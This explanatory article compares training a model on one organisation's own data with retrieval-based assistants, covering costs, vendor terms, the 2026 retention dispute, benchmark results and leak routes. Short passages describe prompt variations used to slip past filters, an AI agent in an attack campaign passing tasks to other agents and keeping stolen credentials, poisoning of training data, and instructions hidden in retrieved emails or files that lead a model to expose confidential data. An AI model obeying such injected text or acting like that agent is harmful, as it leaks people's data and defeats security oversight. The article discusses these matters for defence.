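# AI models trained for one organisation on its own data: security gains, capability costs and remaining leaks

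## What it means to train a model for one organisation

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what should come next. The best-known models each serve millions of customers from a single set of trained numbers. Some organisations instead want a model that is trained on their own contracts, patient notes or engineering manuals and closed to outsiders. They hope it will give better answers on internal matters and leave fewer ways for internal text to leak. But "our own model" can mean several arrangements, which differ in ways that matter for security.

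Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group with four urban hospitals and about 350 outpatient sites, have twice built their own model, with a different meaning of "own" each time.

### What training does to a model

A model consists mostly of parameters, millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Software first cuts text into tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. At each point in a training passage, the model uses its parameters to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The training software looks up which token actually does come next and works out, for each parameter, whether nudging it up or down would have made that token more likely. Then it nudges them all. In symbols, with θ for the parameters and x_t for the token at position t, the error at that position is

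L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

and each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size that the engineers choose. In practice they average the error over many passages before taking a step, and they take a great many steps.

Each passage in the training data slightly changes the model's parameters, and these changes mix with those from every other passage, so the model does not store documents as separate files. It mostly learns general patterns, such as the usual order of a discharge summary or which drugs go with which diagnosis. It also retains some passages nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

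Placing a document in the model's input, unlike training on it, leaves the parameters unchanged, so the document affects only the answer to that request. This difference matters most when somebody wants a document deleted. A firm can delete a file from a document store and the next search will not find it, but there is no single place in the parameters from which to delete a training document. Microsoft tells customers of Copilot Tuning, a service that trains models on a firm's own files, that they must retrain the model if a person whose data went into it makes a valid deletion request under the GDPR, the European data protection law.

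### Five ways to get an own model

Training from scratch gives internal data the most influence over a model, because the parameters start as random numbers and everything the model learns comes from text its makers chose. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, NYU Langone's first model, which was built this way. It has 109 million parameters, very few by current standards, and was trained on 7.25 million notes about 387,144 patients. The software hid 15% of the tokens, and the model learned to fill them in rather than to predict the next token. Training took three weeks on 24 graphics processors.

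The hospital's second model, Lang1, is larger and can write text. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained it in sizes up to 7 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text (*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2026). Training the 1-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 processors, which would cost roughly $180,000 at cloud prices.

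Few companies train a model from scratch. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) found that the firms going furthest with customisation generally pick an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, and train it further. This base model is a general one, trained mostly on public data. Continued pre-training trains the base model on a large body of new text, using the same next-token procedure.

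Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, trained its own model from Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes a training mixture of 200 billion tokens in three roughly equal parts: the company's own documents, synthetic text that other models produced by rephrasing those documents, and general material such as web pages, mathematics and code. The general material is there to limit forgetting. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains that training on a narrow domain can overwrite abilities the model already had, and that no known remedy fully prevents this. The final training run cost under $450,000 in computing, and the whole development effort, including staff, cost about $40 million.

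Fine-tuning is shorter training on examples of a particular task or on a smaller set of documents. At NYU Langone the examples were discharge notes, each labelled with whether the patient came back within 30 days. Jiang and colleagues found that Lang1's predictions of such outcomes stayed close to chance, or below it, throughout its initial training and became useful only after fine-tuning. Commercial fine-tuning is aimed more at writing. Microsoft (2025) gave the example of a law firm whose tuned assistant drafts documents and arguments in the firm's style.

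Adapter training is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters beside it. The usual method is LoRA. For example, one layer of a model might hold a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in total. LoRA freezes W and adds the product BA of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, so that the layer computes with W + BA. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W, and training on the internal data changes only these. NYU Langone's researchers used LoRA on a 70-billion-parameter open model because they did not have enough memory to train all of it. Adapters appeal to providers because one base model can serve many customers, with a different adapter for each.

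With retrieval, software searches the organisation's documents when a user asks a question and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, without training the model on internal data. The ordinary Microsoft 365 Copilot does this with a customer's emails, files and chats, and Microsoft states that it uses neither the retrieved material nor users' prompts to train the underlying models. Whether this counts as an "own model" is debatable, since every customer uses the same parameters, but it is the main alternative to having one. Firms also combine retrieval with training, as in Microsoft's tuned assistants, which search live company data too.

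Who ends up holding what depends on the route and on whether the organisation runs it or buys it:

| Route | What internal text changes | If the organisation runs it | If it buys a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Every parameter, from a random start | It holds the documents, parameters and machines | The provider's machines hold documents and parameters during training |
| Continued pre-training | Usually every parameter, from a base model | It holds all three, though outsiders have the base model too | The provider supplies base model and machines; the customer uploads documents |
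| Fine-tuning | Existing parameters, usually by less | The same | The provider keeps the tuned parameters and gives the customer sole use |
| Adapter | Only the small added set | It holds a copy of the base model and the adapter | The provider holds one base model for everybody and an adapter per customer |
| Retrieval | Nothing | It holds the documents, a copy of a model and the machines | Documents sit in the customer's account on the provider's machines, beside a shared model |

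Depth of training is separate from control over the result. With AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, a customer can start from an early, partly trained version of Amazon's model, which is close to the deepest form of training, but AWS runs the training on machines it manages. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* is a comparable offer that customers can run on their own infrastructure. A hospital that runs retrieval with a downloaded model on its own servers does no training but keeps everything on site.

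Sole use of a model also gives an organisation less control than having its own copy. For one of its fine-tuning services, Microsoft says that only the customer can use the tuned model and can delete it at any time, but cannot download it. Such a model is available only as long as the provider supports it. OpenAI, for example, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. Existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, and the models they have already tuned will stop working when the base model is retired. Models built on GPT-4.1 will stop on 14 January 2027.

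### Two meanings of "only internal data"

A claim that a model uses only internal data can mean that no outside text was used to build it. NYUTron's makers, for example, took all of its training text from a hospital's records and built the model's 50,000-token vocabulary from those notes.

Much more often the claim means that no other organisation's private data went in, with public data allowed. Lang1 fits this second meaning. Its makers sampled equally from hospital notes and web text, so about half of its training data was public. Thomson fits it more loosely. A third of its continued pre-training mixture was general material, and the whole mixture was added to whatever data Alibaba had already used to train Qwen, the model Thomson is built on. Chen and colleagues' list of what the company does and does not control includes "No control over data used to train open-weight model." Thomson's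 private data comes from one organisation, but people outside that organisation also use the model, because Thomson Reuters runs it inside products it sells and has published the parameters of the smaller version.

Vendors usually sell models in the second sense, and their promises concern where the customer's data goes, not what the model was originally trained on. Microsoft says that training data is not available to other customers or to OpenAI, that nobody trains general models on it without the customer's permission, and that only the customer can use the tuned model. All of this can be true of a model whose abilities come almost entirely from the public internet. AWS presents mixing customer data with data selected by Amazon as an advantage, because it limits forgetting.

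The second meaning also requires some trust. Jiang and colleagues list the training data of one base model they tested, Llama 3.2, as an "unnamed public mix" of 9 trillion tokens. A hospital that starts from such a model can vouch for the data it added, but it can't really be sure that the original 9 trillion tokens included no leaked documents from other firms.

An organisation's internal text can also contain information about people outside it. The notes used to train Lang1 are about 11.7 million patients, and a law firm's files consist largely of its clients' secrets. The people a leak would harm most may have had no say in whether their information was used for training.

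### Whom to keep out, and of what

An organisation that wants its own model may be worried about any of four parties, and an arrangement that stops one may do nothing to stop another.

Jiang and colleagues argue against sending identifiable patient notes to outside services. They add that removing names to the standard of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may not help, because the model that processes the notes may be able to work out who the patients are. They propose keeping both the data and the model on the hospital's own machines. However, they tested GPT-4o through an installation they describe both as on-premises and as hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. So even a hospital that follows this approach seems to rely on a provider's contract for some work.

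A firm may also worry that its text will shape a model that competitors using the same provider can query. Separate parameters for each customer prevent this, as long as the provider never loads the wrong ones.

Outside attackers might steal the parameters, break into the machines, or query a public-facing model. A private model gives them fewer ways to attack if only staff can access it, but it also gathers a lot of sensitive material in one place.

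The last party is the organisation's own staff. A billing clerk at a hospital should not read psychiatric notes, but a model trained on all the hospital's records has the same parameters for every user, so it could reveal those notes to the clerk. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning addresses this before training by leaving out any file that the tuned model's intended user groups cannot open. A model meant for the whole staff can therefore learn only from what those groups may read.

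All four can get at internal text in two ways. The first is through the model's parameters. Someone with access to the model, or to a stolen copy, can get it to reproduce training text or reveal that a certain record was in the training data. The second is through the surrounding system, meaning everything that stores or carries text near the model, such as document stores, logs, databases and emails.

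NYUTron shows how much of the exposure can lie in the second. During its trial in early 2022, when a doctor signed a discharge summary, the records software sent the full text to a dedicated server. The model there computed the probability that the patient would return, and a second server wrote the result to a database and emailed the doctor. By the end of the trial, that database held 29,287 complete notes alongside the predictions. Anyone who got into it could read the notes themselves, whereas someone who could only query the model would get one number per note, and training NYUTron differently would not have changed that.

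Bought services also keep copies of the training data. Copilot Tuning stores a snapshot of the training files beside the tuned model, and Microsoft says that deleting the tuned assistant deletes both. According to *(Updated) Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT firm itelio, Microsoft may keep tuning data for up to two years during the public preview unless someone deletes it earlier. With retrieval, the fetched documents are not in the model's parameters, so their security depends entirely on the surrounding system, meaning the search index, the permission checks and the logs.

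## The case for training each organisation's model in isolation

Supporters of isolated training argue that a firm's internal knowledge sets it apart from its competitors, so it should not hand that knowledge to an AI company that also serves those competitors. They say the firm should instead train a model on its own material and give no one else access. Several prominent executives made this case in the summer of 2026, during a dispute over how long AI providers keep their customers' text.

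### The argument from ownership

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay called "The Reverse Information Paradox" on 12 July 2026. PPC Land explains that the title reverses an idea from a 1962 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow saw that information is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has little reason to pay afterwards. Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer has to reveal information. A firm pays money and also gives up what he calls "the proprietary knowledge you must reveal to make that intelligence useful" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*).

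Much of this knowledge is not in any document. Nadella points to the prompts people write, the tools that AI agents use and especially the corrections people make when a model is wrong. "Every correction is distilled into institutional know-how," he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026). Suppose a claims handler at an insurer keeps changing the same sentence in a model's draft letters. The handler is putting into words a rule that no manual contains. A provider that learned from such corrections at every insurer could end up competing with all of them. The insurer therefore has a reason to keep the corrections secret, and also to train on them, since they could improve a model of its own.

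Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, said on CNBC in July that business customers were privately "livid" with their AI vendors. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said customers instead want to "own the means of production". Palantir followed with nine points on "AI sovereignty". The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* quotes one of them as "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate", where "weights" means a model's parameters.

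Elisa Salamanca, head of product at the French developer Mistral AI, told VentureBeat that any company can adopt the models already on the market, so a firm that wants an advantage over its rivals has to use its proprietary information. Her examples include hedge funds with private programming languages for trading, and the telecoms company Ericsson, which has an internal language that was not in any public model's training data. I find this the strongest part of the case. The text that a firm is least willing to send outside has never been public, so it is often the text least represented in public models' training data.

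All three companies sell a remedy. Nadella recommends "proprietary learning environments" in the cloud, with software for switching between AI providers, and Nolan points out that Microsoft sells both. Palantir says its platform lets a firm use any model without exposing the firm's know-how. The warnings may still be right, but in the remarks Nolan reports, neither Nadella nor Karp names a case in which an AI company trained on a business customer's data without permission.

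### The dispute over retention

The biggest controversy began when Anthropic required 30 days' storage of customers' inputs and outputs for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied from 9 June 2026 on every platform that offered them. Some businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider promised to keep no copy of this data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* described the new rule as overriding those agreements. Older Claude models stayed under the old terms, so a customer could keep zero retention only by not using the new ones.

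In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic said that it stored conversations because some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each request and then discards it cannot detect the repetition. Anthropic said that its staff could not read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, automated systems had flagged it, and a log that the reviewers could not alter would record each access.

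Customers disliked the rule, though accounts differ on how much. An adviser to companies, who spoke anonymously because his firm works closely with Anthropic, told Forlini that many had an "almost allergic reaction". Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that businesses generally understood the rule's purpose, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on those terms.

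In a post on 19 August, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI restated its zero-retention offer and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the stored conversations on infrastructure it controls, OpenAI's software looks for patterns across them, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type of any suspicious activity. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that it reached public beta in late November.

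The two companies' published terms in November 2026 were closer than the quarrel suggests:

| | Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | OpenAI's service for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training on business data | Only with explicit permission | Only if the customer opts in |
| Storage by default | At least 30 days | Up to 30 days, or longer where law or the prevention of harm requires it |
| Zero retention | A temporary option with Fable, for eligible customers' internal applications | Needs OpenAI's approval |
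| Storage in the customer's own cloud | In public beta | Open to zero-retention customers who set it up |
| Who learns of suspected misuse | The customer's security team | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |

In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to modify or withdraw the temporary option. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, after written notice. Its staff may then read content that its software has flagged if OpenAI thinks this is necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore impose on individual customers something close to what Anthropic imposed on all customers.

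Both companies deny the more serious charge of training on customers' data without permission. Anthropic says that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission" and never will, and OpenAI says that it has not trained on data sent through its developer service since March 2023 unless the customer opted in. Customers have to take these statements largely on trust. Forlini also reports that data security experts worry that providers could learn how their customers operate without training on their text. Anthropic's change in June, however, concerned how long it stored text, not whether it trained on it.

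The dispute also gives less support to isolated training than its most vocal participants suggest. It concerned prompts and answers, which a provider handles whenever it runs a model, regardless of who trained it or on what data. A firm that fine-tunes its own model but runs it on a provider's machines still sends every prompt there, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own premises has no retention problem, even if it never trains the model.

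### What is on offer

In March 2026 Mistral launched Forge, which lets organisations train models on their own data. It covers training on large collections of internal documents, further training on particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model for outputs that pass the organisation's own tests. Mistral lists Ericsson, the European Space Agency and the chip-equipment maker ASML among the first partners. VentureBeat reports that customers who train on their own machines pay Mistral a licence fee but nothing for computing.

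Salamanca claimed of these customers that "we don't see anything of it". That is a stronger promise than a retention policy, because the data never reaches Mistral. But customers can also hire Mistral's scientists to work alongside their own teams, and those scientists presumably see some of the data.

Amazon Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, separates customers from one another but not from AWS, which runs the training. This may matter little to a hospital or bank that already trusts AWS with its files, but it rules the product out for a hedge fund that keeps its code off the cloud altogether.

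Thomson Reuters did the work itself, with no more than three dozen engineers and scientists. Chen and colleagues define sovereignty as an organisation's ability to build, deploy and govern its AI independently, and they divide it into five kinds:

- Training and model: a firm can achieve most of this by starting from an open-weight model.
- Data and tools: a firm can have full control of its private data, but none over the data behind the base model.
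- Governance and ethics: a firm can train a model towards its own written principles, within the limits of current alignment methods.
- Infrastructure: open-source software covers most needs, but the firm still depends on the makers of critical hardware.
- Economics: a firm can run the model at cost and choose when to update it, but the price and supply of hardware remain uncertain.

Much of this list is about dependence on suppliers, and confidentiality is only one part of it. A firm might reasonably want all five items, but getting them might not make its documents any safer.

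### Where each security gain comes from

How much security a firm gains from an isolated model depends on what it would otherwise use. The gain looks large compared with a model trained on many customers' pooled text. It is smaller compared with what Anthropic and OpenAI sell to businesses by default, which is a shared model that isn't trained on any customer's data.

The clearest gain is that no other customer's model learns from the firm's data. The data changes only parameters that the firm alone can query, so competitors cannot extract it from their own models, whatever prompts they use. Separate training guarantees this as long as nobody mixes up the data sets or loads the wrong model. A contract that forbids training on customer data also protects the firm from competitors, and it keeps the text out of every model's parameters. A firm that moves from such a contract to a model trained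 on its own data therefore creates a new place from which its text might leak.

Whether isolated training reduces what the provider sees depends on who owns the machines. If the firm trains and runs the model on its own servers, the provider receives neither the documents nor the questions. If the firm buys isolated training as a service, the provider may well see more than it would with retrieval. A provider that runs only the model in a retrieval system receives the few passages relevant to each question, but a training service needs the whole collection. The storage terms can also be looser. OpenAI lists uploaded files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for zero retention and keeps them until the customer deletes them, so a zero-retention customer who fine-tunes a model there has more data stored with OpenAI than one who only asks questions.

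Customer-held storage gives a customer partial protection through contract and encryption, without training a model. Pogorelec reports that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers encrypt the stored data with their own keys, and neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the conversations. The provider's computers must still process each prompt to answer it, and its monitoring software reads stored prompts.

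Isolation can also limit how many organisations one breach exposes, but this protection comes from separate machines, accounts and encryption keys, and separate parameters alone don't provide it. If a provider keeps a thousand customers' adapters in one storage system under one set of administrator passwords, an intruder with those passwords can copy them all. A breach that exposes fewer firms can also be more likely. To take invented numbers, suppose a provider has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all thousand customers, while a typical firm running its own servers has a 3% chance of a breach that exposes only itself. Moving to its own servers makes each firm three times as likely to suffer a breach, but makes it less likely that all thousand suffer one together. That reduction matters much more to a regulator than to an individual firm.

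The risk of poisoned data is a better argument for isolated training. Poisoning means planting text in a training set so that the model learns something harmful, such as recommending a particular supplier or writing insecure code. In a pooled model, one careless or malicious contributor can affect everyone. Isolated training limits the damage to the organisation whose data contained the planted text. The benefit is again smaller when the alternative is a shared model that is not trained on customer data, since customers cannot poison its training set. Isolation also does not help if the planted text was in the training data of a base model that many firms use.

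Separate parameters help most with deletion. If only one organisation's private data went into a model or adapter, the organisation can delete it and its training files without harming anyone else's service. A provider with a pooled model would have to retrain it for everybody or leave the departing customer's influence in place. However, deleting a model removes everything at once, so the organisation must still retrain to remove one person's records. Deletion also works only if the organisation can find every copy. In *Build AI models that know your enterprise*, Mistral AI offers to track versions of models, data sets and training runs, which would help an organisation identify the models that learned from a bad file and return to an earlier version, although every saved version is another copy to delete.

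Holding a model's parameters protects an organisation if somebody else withdraws the model. Nolan reports that a US government decision to block access to Fable 5 led companies to consider spreading their work across several vendors. Smaller changes also cause trouble, and Salamanca described firms whose products crashed when a provider's new model gave longer answers. A firm with its own copy of a model can keep using the same version for years, even if it didn't train the model itself.

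Isolated training by itself provides three of these gains: it keeps an organisation's data out of competitors' models, confines the effects of poisoned data to one model, and allows data to be deleted without affecting other organisations. The other gains depend on who runs the machines, who holds the keys and what the contract allows.

### What the organisation takes on

Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility." Customers can easily underestimate this trade because they don't see much of the security work a provider does.

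The firm must first guard the model's parameters, which are now confidential and easy to carry away. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Even a 397-billion-parameter model takes up only about 800 gigabytes, less than many portable drives hold. Unlike an outsider who can only send queries to the firm's server, a thief with a copy can query the model for months with no limit on the number of attempts and no log for the owner to inspect.

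An organisation that runs its own model also has to patch the servers and the software that runs the model, manage the encryption keys, check who has access and respond when something fails at night. SiliconANGLE describes operational sovereignty as "You hold the keys, you get paged at 3 a.m." A large bank already has staff for this work, but a law firm of forty people probably does not, and moving from a well-run provider to its own server could easily make the firm less secure.

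Self-hosting also removes the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI spent the autumn trying to make acceptable. Anthropic's September threat report, as Pogorelec recounts, described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A self-hosting firm can search the complete logs of its own model's use for such behaviour, but it has to build or buy the tools, and it cannot compare its traffic with other victims' traffic. Monitoring is still needed when only employees use the model, because an intruder can steal an employee's login and an agent can exceed its instructions without one.

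The firm also has to test the model's safety, and repeat the tests after each round of training. Thomson shows that training can lower safety scores while improving others. Chen and colleagues raised the Qwen base model's score for political neutrality from 51.5 to 97.3, but its score on adversarial tests, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave, fell from 95.9 to 93.4, and a separate robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3. They did not run the adversarial tests on closed commercial models, because those probably have protective systems that their makers don't disclose. A firm that runs its own model has no such systems unless it installs them.

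However much work a firm does in-house, it cannot see the base model's training data or tell whether anyone tampered with the model before publication. It can test the finished model's behaviour, as Thomson Reuters did with political neutrality, but it will find only the problems it thinks to test for.

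## The case for a shared model that looks up internal documents

A firm that trains a model on its secrets has to guard the model as closely as the secrets. The main alternative is retrieval, often called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keeps internal text out of the model's parameters. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls it the default for companies that need answers about documents the model's vendor did not train on.

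Intelligence agencies have an especially strong reason to prefer a shared model that looks up internal documents, because they keep secrets from most of their own staff. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst who now researches defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Fortune that an AI system can't do its job if an agency holds material back from it, but if you "feed it enough, it knows too much" (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*).

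Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave German an example. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If the agency trained one assistant on all its files, she could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in an Asian country. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Raymond said. He now runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But the problem he describes is real, and a hospital faces the same one in keeping psychiatric notes from its billing clerks.

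### How retrieval works

Suppose this analyst asks a retrieval-based assistant for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. Long before she asks, software splits the agency's reports into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the vectors and passages in a searchable index, along with a record of who may read each document. Germany's data protection authorities, who publish joint guidance as the DSK, describe this preparation in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They warn that cutting documents at a fixed length can separate statements that belong together, which makes later searches worse.

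When the analyst asks her question, the assistant sends it to the index with proof of her identity. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, one commercial service then looks up the user's groups and adds them to the search as a filter. The search returns a passage only if its document's access control list, the list of people or groups allowed to read it, includes the user or one of her groups. German describes a simpler arrangement, in which the analyst's library contains no China documents. In both arrangements, ordinary software decides what the model receives, so no wording of a question can make the model reveal a report it has never received.

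For the search itself, the embedding model converts the question into a vector q. The software compares q with the vector d of each passage, usually by computing

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software keeps the highest-scoring passages, often five or ten. An older method, BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Some systems combine both methods.

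The software then adds the chosen passages to the model's input, along with the question. The model writes its answer from these passages, and the assistant can list their source documents. According to German, secure systems often delete the questions and answers when the session ends, while the documents stay in the library. If an outside provider runs the model, the provider's retention terms still apply to the passages it receives.

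### What the organisation gains

An administrator can revoke someone's access without retraining a model, though the change may not take effect immediately. Microsoft says permission changes affect search results only after the service has copied them into the index. For files in SharePoint, its document store, a change to a file's own permissions takes effect after the next successful indexing run, but a change inherited from a folder or site requires someone to trigger a refresh. Microsoft also offers a way to search SharePoint directly, which applies SharePoint's own permissions instead of a copied list.

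Deleting a document needs no retraining either, as long as the organisation removes it from both the index and the original store. The DSK points out that an organisation can easily update or delete indexed data, or disclose it to a person who asks what the organisation holds about them. None of this changes the base model, so it doesn't remedy any unlawful use of personal data in that model's training.

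Citations let a reader check an answer against its source, which is valuable for a ship count or a contract clause, where a wrong answer can sound right. But they don't improve the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* notes that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it.

Finally, the organisation can switch to a stronger general model when one appears. The documents and index are separate from the model that writes the answers, so the organisation needs to rebuild the index only if it changes the embedding model. A firm with its own trained model has to repeat the training each time it moves to a new base model.

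### How well it works

The most discouraging figures for retrieval come from C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses. The company's own programming language, used to define data and business logic, is absent from public training data. *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal test of 97 coding tasks. Each task gave the model an empty function and a description of what the function should do, and software then tested the code the model wrote.

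GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 11% of the tasks when the system searched C3 AI's documentation once, which was not measurably better than having no documentation. When they worked as agents, taking several steps and using tools that gave them information about the platform, they passed 60–61% but took about two minutes per response. Narwhal, a 27-billion-parameter model that C3 AI trained on its own code, passed 74% and took less than a second per response.

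C3 AI sells the alternative to retrieval and wrote both the test and the language, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Even so, the low score for a single search is plausible, because a programmer who has never seen a language can't write it well from a few pages of its manual. The agents reached 60% with none of C3 AI's code in their parameters, which matters for security. On this test, the trained model scored about 14 percentage points higher and responded much faster, but training it meant putting the code into a model.

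Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong got the opposite ranking on private code, with retrieval ahead of fine-tuning (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *RAG or Fine-tuning?*). They took about 160,000 internal C++ files from the Tencent department that runs WeChat and used 120,000 of them both as the search library and as training data. They then asked six small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to supply the next line of code in 50,000 excerpts from other files. On average, the unadapted models produced exactly the right line 24.8% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 44.2%, the best form of retrieval to 53.8%, and the two together to 57.4%.

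The search method made a large difference. Simple word matching with BM25 did best, while one of the embedding models did no better than picking passages at random. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) suggests a reason that applies beyond code: embedding models have seen few internal codenames and acronyms. Retrieval also slowed the models down, because five retrieved pieces of code lengthened the average input from 246 tokens to about 2,500. Fine-tuning instead lowered the models' average score on HumanEval, a public test of general programming, from 44.7% to 34.0%.

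*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) tested four models at BMW on questions about car manuals, and two of them also on internal reports of vehicle defects. Retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. With retrieval, the open-weight Llama 3.3 performed about as well as GPT-4o on the manuals, so a firm may be able to keep the whole system on its own servers without losing much quality. However, the evaluation relies heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote the questions and graded the answers.

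Sturm and colleagues also counted the cost of users' time. If a user who gets a wrong answer finds the right one by hand, their formula for the expected cost of a question reduces to

cost = G + V + H(1 − S)

Here G is the cost of running the system, V the cost of checking the answer, H the cost of finding it by hand and S the share of answers that are correct. They set V at $0.10 and H at $1. Suppose, using invented figures for G and S, that retrieval raises G from $0.01 to $0.03 and S from 40% to 80%. The cost per question then falls from $0.71 to $0.33. This is why retrieval was the cheapest method overall at BMW even though it cost the most to run.

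The best recent evidence for training comes from a Beijing heating company. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Wnuan*, generated about 221,000 question-and-answer pairs from the company's documents and fine-tuned an open-weight model on these pairs and general examples. They then applied reinforcement learning to the questions the model still got wrong. On 707 test questions, the share of answers that were at least partly correct rose from 52.8% to 80.1% after fine-tuning and 91.5% after reinforcement learning. The original model reached only 73.0% when given retrieval instead of training. Adding retrieval to the trained models made them worse.

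This result is impressive, but the comparison favours training. Shi and colleagues removed exact copies of the test questions from the training data, yet 458 of the 707 still had a very close match there. Their retrieval system was also basic, and for 274 questions none of the five passages it found came from the right area of the business. They gave retrieval only to their own 32-billion-parameter model and its trained versions. GPT-5.4 scored 67.8% without any company documents, and they did not test how much better it would do with them. A firm choosing between training a small model and renting a strong one needs that comparison most.

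An experiment on public data helps explain why the results for training vary so much. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked three models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, after the models' original training data ended. Further training on raw articles helped little, while training on question-and-answer pairs beat retrieval. Some of that gain probably came from practice with the format, since the training questions were also multiple-choice.

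| Comparison | Task | Unadapted model | With retrieval | After training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgoshaie and colleagues | Functions in C3 AI's own language | Not given | 11%; 60–61% for agents with tools | 74% | Not given |
| Wang and colleagues | Next line of Tencent's code | 24.8% | 53.8% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| Shi and colleagues | Questions on a heating company's documents | 52.8% | 73.0% | 80.1%; 91.5% with reinforcement learning | 76.2%; 81.8% with reinforcement learning |
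| Yang and colleagues | Questions on public events of 2024 | 28–33% | 65–75% | 32–39% on raw text; 81–88% on question-and-answer pairs | Not given |

Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern on private documents. Training on raw chunks of text gave 52.3%, about what the untrained model scored, while training on question-and-answer pairs gave 83.5%. Training seems to work when its examples resemble the eventual task. Raw code was good enough at Tencent because predicting the next line is close to what the models did in training. An organisation that trains a model on its raw documents may risk leaks from the parameters for little benefit.

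Retrieval is therefore sensible to try first for looking up facts, and training is more promising where the model has to work fluently in an unfamiliar language or system. Firms that train their own models still use general ones. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters' own model, Thomson, handles only 5–10% of the model use in the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, and that commercial and smaller models handle the rest.

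### The leaks that remain

An assistant that uses retrieval can still show documents to the wrong person, most simply because a permission is wrong. If someone once shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, the assistant can retrieve it for any employee. Employees previously had to know where the file was, but now an ordinary question about pay might bring it up. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot customers had found the tool could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

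The software that checks permissions can also fail. Two preview versions of Azure AI Search from 2025 returned every document if an application had valid credentials but did not specify which user was asking. Since November 2025, the service has withheld protected documents in that case. Microsoft also warns that the service may not enforce all of a file's permissions if the list exceeds 32 entries for one type of storage or 1,000 for SharePoint.

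Retrieved documents are another risk, because a model receives them together with the user's request and can't reliably tell information from instructions. Someone who can get text into an email or shared file may therefore be able to influence what the model looks up and writes. Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft showed that this can expose confidential data even when the user reads the model's draft before sending it. They argue that filters on inputs and outputs catch such text only some of the time.

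A reply can also reach someone who isn't cleared for its sources, even without an attacker. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to draft an email to Bob. The search correctly uses Alice's permissions and finds a revenue figure that she is allowed to see but Bob isn't. If the assistant includes the figure in the draft and Alice sends it without noticing, Bob learns it.

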